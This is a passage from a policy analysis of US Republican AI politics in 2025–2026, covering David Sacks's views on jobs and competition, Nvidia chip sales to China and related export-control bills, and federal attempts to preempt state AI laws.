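Sacks's last argument was that the models needed people to give them context, prompt them heavily and check their output, and that they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). He was more afraid of an "Orwellian" outcome in which one company or faction controlled AI, and he saw competition as the protection against it.

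Sacks was right in 2025 that no company had pulled far ahead. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff at the time, predicted one for 2027, so the lack of a takeoff by August 2025 was weak evidence about whether one would happen. Vance had read the forecast and discussed it with the columnist Ross Douthat in May. He was less dismissive than Sacks and wondered whether an American pause would do any good if China did not pause too.

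Competition also reduces only one of the fears, that of a monopoly on AI. It does nothing to stop a terrorist from misusing a model, and companies in a close race have a reason to shorten their safety tests. If open models follow the frontier as closely as Sacks thought, any dangerous ability in a frontier model will soon be available to everyone. The Action Plan, which Sacks had signed with Kratsios and Rubio two weeks earlier, treats that kind of risk as near. Lichtenberg countered Sacks's optimism about jobs with a report of a 140 percent jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates." Those were employers' own explanations, and "technological updates" includes much besides AI.

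Since then the argument from competition has held up fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close rivals in late 2026. The hope for American open models has done worse, as the best ones remained Chinese. The claim about human guidance has held up worst. AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, with little prompting, and they do a growing share of the leading companies' own research. This is the mechanism that worried people who predicted a takeoff, though the takeoff Sacks ruled out has not happened, since no single model has left the others behind. Sacks left his post in 2026, the year the administration began to give CAISI a larger role in testing frontier models.

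## Chip sales to China and the objections of security hawks

The administration let the chip designer Nvidia resume some sales to China in July 2025, the same month that its AI Action Plan called for tighter chip controls. Republicans who think the United States must stay ahead of China disagree about which of these policies helps. In December 2024, Askonas told Lee that Trump's appointments suggested an administration ready to do whatever it could to keep China from getting the best AI technology, including through cloud computing. The administration then loosened the controls over much of the next two years, and by late 2026 Republicans in Congress were trying to write limits into law.

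### Why Washington controls chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 and argues that export controls on semiconductors are a means of controlling AI. A government can hardly stop an algorithm or a downloaded model from crossing a border, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can do that. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them. All three depend on American technology, which gives Washington a claim to regulate sales even between foreign countries.

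The president also has unusually strong legal powers over chip exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed, the Commerce Department can require licenses for sensitive exports and change the rules without first taking public comments. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect safety test results was much easier to challenge.

In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed under the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, computed far more slowly but could read data from memory quickly, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that advanced AI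 chips need. A week before Biden left office, it issued a rule rationing chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, most other countries got quotas, and China remained barred. The quotas were meant to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting the chips through third countries.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rationing rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to buy large numbers of American chips.

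The administration was at first stricter toward China than Biden had been. In April 2025 it required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, which amounted to a ban. It reversed that decision in July after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and hawks objected that a payment does not make a sale safer. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip anyway. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July.

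On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The government compares chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, nearly seven times as much. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, score 36,000 or more.

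The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on January 15. For chips scoring below 21,000, the bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, now reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional problem.

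The government granted licenses in May 2026, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Demand then grew, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported sales of $2.4 billion in the next quarter, after which Nvidia stopped shipping.

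Nvidia announced the halt on November 17, a day after new federal rules tightened the controls. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang had stepped down the week before, partly over a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer that prosecutors are investigating for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang was chief executive again by early December, when he told Congress he had shared no sensitive information.

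The administration was divided too. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved curbs three times while Lutnick, the commerce secretary, held them up. In early December 2026, companies could still apply to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia was not selling it there, and the presumption of refusal still applied to Blackwell chips.

### The case for selling

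Within the administration, Sacks, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended sales. They reasoned that China will get AI chips regardless, so Washington can mainly influence whose chips they are. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software tools, and switching to another company's tools takes time and money. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, their work makes American products more useful. If they have to switch, they will fix the faults in the tools of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which will make Huawei easier for other countries to adopt. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

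Supporters of the sales also worried that without American competition, Huawei would have its home market largely to itself and could spend the profits on research and bigger factories, while Nvidia would lose income that it could spend on staying ahead. American companies would still keep the best chips, they argued, because the ones on offer to China were at least a generation old. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," as Technopolis News reported. Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem."

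Allowing chip sales to China is closer to the Republican Party's older support for open trade, although a free trader would not want the government to take a quarter of the price.

### The case for scarcity

The hawks include Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Jim Banks of Indiana, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho. In the House, the best known are John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chair the committees on China and on foreign affairs. Within the administration, Rubio reportedly advised Trump in October 2025 against selling Blackwell chips to China.

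Security hawks argue that China has the researchers and electricity to match the United States and mainly lacks chips. Its factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, so China cannot quickly end the shortage just by spending more, and each imported H200 eases it. Developers need computing power to test ideas and serve customers as well as to train models, and an army could use it to run thousands of AI agents at once. Hawks also doubt that Beijing will let the country become dependent on Nvidia. They expect it to buy American chips for as long as it needs them and to support Huawei throughout.

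The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. If they did, the chip sales would work against the administration's plan to have other countries rely on American AI.

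### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate most favorable to Huawei. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

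These numbers weaken the argument about Huawei's home market, because a company that already sells everything it can make loses few customers when a competitor arrives. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. For the next few years, then, H200s would mostly supplement Huawei's chips in China rather than replace them, and Huawei is in no position to take over other countries' markets.

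The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so three million of them would provide 3.4 times as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. That supports the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate. But based on Epoch AI's figures, the council exaggerates when it writes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That increase would bring Huawei to 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

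*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent.

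Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their study does not measure China's total computing power, which also includes many smaller sites, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But it does help show how large the licensed sales were. If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales to China in one quarter amounted to 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as Huawei had installed at Horinger.

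The argument about software has more support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. Scarcity gives those developers a reason to fix the software. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. However, serving users on weaker chips is easier than training a frontier model on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines another Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, and how close the country is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

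The controls have probably sped up the move to Huawei, as Huang warned, although Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It is less clear that sales would slow that move. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Beijing decides how much of the market Nvidia can have, Washington cannot rely on sales to limit Huawei's growth.

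The hawks have more trouble showing that a chip shortage has held back Chinese models, which were only some months behind the American frontier in late 2026. They can answer that the gap would be smaller if China had more chips, and that a shortage limits how many people and agents a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. The production figures support the hawks' position on the H200 for the rest of this decade. After that, the outcome depends on whether China learns to make its own memory chips and chip-printing machines, and equipment restrictions probably affect that more than Nvidia's sales do.

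### The bills to bind the president

The hawks wanted a statute because a president can loosen an export rule as easily as tighten it. In 2025 Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in that year's defense bill, but a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got it removed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The January 2026 rule has a similar condition about American orders, but the Commerce Department can drop that condition at any time.

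The hawks returned in 2026 with three bills:

- Banks's AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over advanced chip exports.
- Cotton's Chip Security Act would require a way of locating advanced chips after their sale, and make exporters report any that buyers divert or tamper with.
- The MATCH Act, from Ricketts, Risch and two Democrats, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories, and apply American controls to their companies if they refused.

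The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42 to 0 in March, Roll Call reported. In the Senate, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to add it and the MATCH Act to a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections. Democrats used the delay to accuse Trump of bargaining away the controls while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

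Trade groups for the chip and AI companies lobbied against the bills, arguing that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Anthropic did not join them. Some buyers may well react that way, but a chip that reports its location is also harder to smuggle. People worried about catastrophic risk have another reason to support tracking, because any agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would require governments to know where the large clusters of chips are.

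House and Senate leaders settled on a single text, so the chambers no longer have competing provisions on chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott of South Carolina, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, and neither chamber had voted on it by the next day.

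The House defense bill includes all three bills. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, the cloud computing loophole that Askonas had expected the administration to close.

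The Blackwell ban would last until about mid-2028 if Trump signed the bill in December. Since his administration was not licensing those chips, the ban would mainly stop him from offering them to Xi in a trade deal. The H200, which Huang and Trump had arranged to sell, would remain subject to case-by-case licensing.

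## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Republicans agree that the federal government should decide which chips can be exported, but they are much more divided over who should make domestic AI law. By 2025 Congress had put almost no duties on AI companies, while state legislatures were passing AI laws every year. Starting that spring, free-market Republicans and the tech right tried to override the state laws through a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order. In 2026 a California Republican included preemption in a bill that would also have regulated frontier developers. None of these efforts had produced a statute by December 2026, and other Republicans were as responsible for that as Democrats.

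### Thierer's learning period

Thierer proposed a moratorium on new AI rules in 2024, a year before Congress took up the idea, according to the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. He called it a "learning period," a term from private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people who fly on private rockets until an accident or a near miss showed a need. The bar, which Congress has extended several times, is an example of permissionless innovation in federal law, though it covers a very small industry.

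Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, made the case for a moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April. State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He argued that large companies could afford to comply with many different laws but start-ups could not. He also argued that Congress and the Clinton administration had spared the internet this problem by setting a national policy early.

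Thierer would have preferred Congress to override state laws as part of a national AI policy. He doubted that members could agree on one, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative. It would have paused certain new federal rules as well as state ones. However, a pause gives anyone who is content without rules less reason to negotiate. An end date limits this problem only if it comes soon.

The idea had some Democratic support. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado warned about a patchwork of state rules when he signed his state's AI law in 2024, and he later endorsed a moratorium, as Thierer noted in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*.

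### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The text, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. Ten years is a very long time in this field, and OpenAI was less than ten years old at the time. The provision exempted laws that treated AI like any other product. Unlike Thierer's version, it put no limit on federal rules, and it covered state laws already in force.

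The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, whose no vote would have defeated the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it.

Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate, too few to end debate on an ordinary bill. They used a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but requires each provision to directly affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws does not, so Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding (The Texas Tribune, 2025). His version added $500 million to BEAD, a federal program for building broadband networks, and a state could receive a share only if it stopped regulating AI for ten years.

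Congress had already given BEAD $42.45 billion in 2021, and senators spent June arguing about whether Cruz's condition applied to that money too. Cruz said it covered only the new $500 million. In a Senate Commerce Committee statement (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of holding $42 billion "hostage." Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the text supported Cantwell. One subsection tied the moratorium to new grants, as Cruz said, but another let the Commerce Department take back grants from a noncompliant state without limiting this power to the new money. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later broke the condition, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant.

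A state that refused the new money was safer but, according to Bullock and Arnold, still at risk. If the department withdrew a grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money back. They also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the condition, as courts had allowed under a similar law on airline deregulation, so a state could not rely on a lenient commerce secretary. In any case, Lutnick had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI," which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took as a sign that he did not consider the condition optional.

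Texas had the largest BEAD allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion. If the department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Texas would have received about $39 million. In return, it would have had to stop enforcing the AI law that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had signed that month. That law bans, among other things, AI systems built to encourage self-harm or to produce sexual images of children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told The Texas Tribune that the condition was "federal overreach" and would stop Texas from enforcing such protections. If Texas had taken the $39 million and a court had later found it in breach, it could have lost the full $3.3 billion.

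If Cruz was right, the condition would have put little pressure on states, since Texas could easily do without $39 million. If Cantwell was right, it was strong enough to deter most states from passing AI laws. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not threaten to withhold states' existing Medicaid money to force them into a new program. But a one-time broadband grant is much smaller than Medicaid funding, which is one of the largest items in any state's budget, so states could not count on winning the same argument.

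### The 99 to 1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin led the Republican opposition to the moratorium in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organized a letter against it from 17 Republican governors. John Cornyn of Texas worried about his state's new law but was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI, because he doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology.

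On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would exempt laws on children's online safety, sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations. Even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents objected that a company could use this phrase to challenge almost any child safety law. Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed about whether the new text applied to the whole $42.45 billion, as Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

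Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, after former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and other populists lobbied her. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

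Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium, so a vote for the amendment did not necessarily mean opposition to preemption. The 47 Democrats and the four leading Republican opponents already made a majority of 51, so other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular provision in the middle of the night. The moratorium lacked a majority, and almost no senator would defend it when it was losing, but the vote does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. The House vote in May is just as poor a measure of support, because members were voting on an entire budget.

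Republicans' later actions are better evidence of their views. Cruz and the House leaders tried again to override state laws within months. Blackburn had objected to removing state laws before federal ones replaced them, not to preemption itself.

### The SANDBOX Act and the defense bill

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that impede an AI product. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and their plans to reduce them. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to object, after which it would be presumed to consent. The White House could overrule an objection. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

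The SANDBOX Act did not affect state laws, but Cruz presented it as the first part of a larger framework that would. Supporters saw it as a way to test products under supervision and identify obsolete rules. Critics feared that an understaffed agency would miss deadlines and lose its influence over safety rules as a result. The bill had little to do with catastrophic risk, since there were hardly any federal rules on frontier models to waive. It did not become law.

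In November, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language, and Trump publicly called for one federal standard. The defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so this time they also needed Democratic votes. Hawley and several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed the plan. In early December, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, conceded that preemption would not be in the bill.

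### Executive Order 14365

Trump acted alone on December 11 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that American companies could not win the AI race under "50 discordant" state standards, and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. Since a president cannot cancel a state law, he told federal agencies to use their existing powers to pressure the states.

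The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose access to their "non-deployment" BEAD money, the part left over once a state had paid for its networks. The administration had cut the program's costs, so about half of the $42.45 billion was left. Other agencies were to consider whether they could refuse grants to states with such laws, or require those states to promise not to enforce the laws while the grant lasted. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.

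Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition on broadband money. A president generally cannot add conditions to a grant unless Congress has authorized them, and Trump acknowledged this limit by applying his condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

The task force also had a difficult job. Trump suggested that state AI laws might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raise them. He also suggested that existing federal regulations might preempt the state laws, but there were few such regulations, and the administration had been looking for more to repeal. A First Amendment challenge to laws that make companies publish reports was more likely to succeed, because companies had already won some such cases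 against state social media laws.

The most unusual theory concerned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump argued could force a model to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs." Supporters could point to Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures as proof that developers distort answers to promote diversity. But Colorado's law covered decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and an employer that declines to act on an accurate prediction is not deceiving anyone.

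The exemptions in Trump's order for child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI limit only what his advisers could recommend to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quotes a text message from Bannon criticizing Sacks, whom he blamed for the repeated failures in Congress. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that Trump had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

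The White House made its recommendation to Congress on March 20, 2026, again asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for what other people do with their models, and to leave enforcement to existing federal agencies rather than create a new one. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." The administration did propose federal measures on children and copyright, which partly met Blackburn's objection. But it still asked states to give up rules on frontier models without proposing federal rules to replace them.

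### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force on AI, proposed the missing federal rules in June 2026, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

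Those developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through certain actions, such as helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers would also have to report the results of their risk assessments whenever they released a new frontier model. They would have 15 days to tell CAISI about the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The draft would also protect employees who reported violations and give CAISI $100 million a year for three years.

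Most of this resembles SB 53, which California passed in 2025, but Obernolte and Trahan added audits. Every six months, an independent organization licensed by CAISI would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The plan would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large they are. This test covers unlikely disasters, which Thierer's conditions for precaution would leave out, but a company that expects enormous benefits could use it to justify a serious risk. Companies would have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, though the draft does not clearly require them to follow the advice. They would not need permission to release a model.

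In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI after its release. State attorneys general could see the companies' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

The ban on state laws is much broader than the federal duties that would replace them. It covers the development of every AI model, while the duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach that threshold, so neither the federal safety rules nor any state's development rules would have applied to them. The timing also favors developers, because state laws would lapse as soon as the Act passed, but companies would have a year to publish a plan and hire an auditor. Those duties would therefore be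 in force for only about two of the three years.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would have overridden state laws including a California one that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. He wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it. That is reasonable, because limiting the preemption clause to the companies and subjects that the federal rules cover would remove most of the problem.

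Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower override of state AI laws in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI and pass laws to protect minors. It would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license the auditors and receive the reports, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

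### Trading preemption for child safety laws

In June 2026, supporters of preemption also offered federal online child safety laws in exchange for it. This was close to the condition Blackburn had set a year earlier. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. A combined bill could therefore give each side something it had failed to pass alone.

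The trade was well suited to Republicans, given their record on children's safety online. But it offered little to people who opposed preemption because of jobs, copyright or catastrophic risk. Many state officials also feared that a federal child safety law would be weaker than their own laws and override them. Congress had not accepted the trade by December.

### The argument inside the party

Republicans who favor preemption point out that a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If California requires a change to the model, people in Texas get the changed version too, although they had no vote on it. In congressional testimony, Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect." In their view, preemption protects the other 49 states from California as much as it protects companies from regulators, so a conservative can support it without abandoning federalism. The Constitution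 gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop states from putting up barriers against one another. Supporters add that China's developers do not have to follow fifty sets of rules.

Their opponents in the party answer that Congress was offering nothing in place of the state laws. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI risks, told The Texas Tribune that blocking the states while Washington did nothing would put innovation ahead of everything else. He compared it to free trade agreements, which also promised growth but hurt American workers. Many of these Republicans regret the 1996 law that shields social media companies and see a moratorium as the same mistake. They also think states can try out laws that Congress may later copy. SB 53, for example, became the model for much of Obernolte's draft.

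The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for the frontier-model laws in California and New York. These are fairly similar and apply to large companies that can afford lawyers, so they are unlikely to decide the race with China. Laws like Colorado's are a heavier burden because they reach thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI to choose employees or tenants, but they govern decisions about a state's own residents, which states have always regulated. The economic case for preemption is therefore strongest for laws on the use of AI, but the constitutional case is stronger for laws on its development. Obernolte's draft overrides only laws on development, which may help explain why it disappointed parts of the industry.

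Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. Thierer wanted a pause on those laws because he thought Congress could not agree on a federal rule, and Blackburn opposed a pause for the same reason. A good enough federal standard could satisfy many Republicans on both sides, but not those who want no new AI regulation or those who think states should always be free to go further.

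### State laws and the position in December 2026

States continued to pass AI laws despite the threats from Washington. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and New York enacted a frontier safety law in the same month as Trump's order. Illinois legislators passed their own bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Texas began enforcing its law in January 2026. The administration had more success in Utah, where it opposed a bill that the legislature did not pass. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans.

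Colorado also scaled back its AI law. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged the law in court, and on May 14, before any judge had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had criticized the original law since the day he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once because of its costs. It is hard to say how much the task force influenced the outcome.

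The Federal Trade Commission was almost four months late with its policy statement, which would not bind courts. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to ask for public comments on a draft, in which it argued that federal law overrides statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

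In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification," the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Cruz and Trump had made it a federal crime in 2025 to share such images without consent. The case shows that the exemptions in Trump's order do little to restrict the government's lawyers, and it was awkward for a party that wants to protect children online.

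It is unclear whether the funding threats have cost any state money. Broadband Breakfast wrote in late November 2026 that the main attempts to override state laws had come from "an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement," none of which is a statute. The Justice Department created another AI task force that month, but its job is to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

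State attorneys general can also use older laws. On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, claiming that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The states relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which every version of preemption since the House bill would have left in place. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

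Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) and will take control in January 2027. Any preemption law will then need their votes as well as Trump's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hoped that the threat of a veto would lead Democrats to settle for light regulation.

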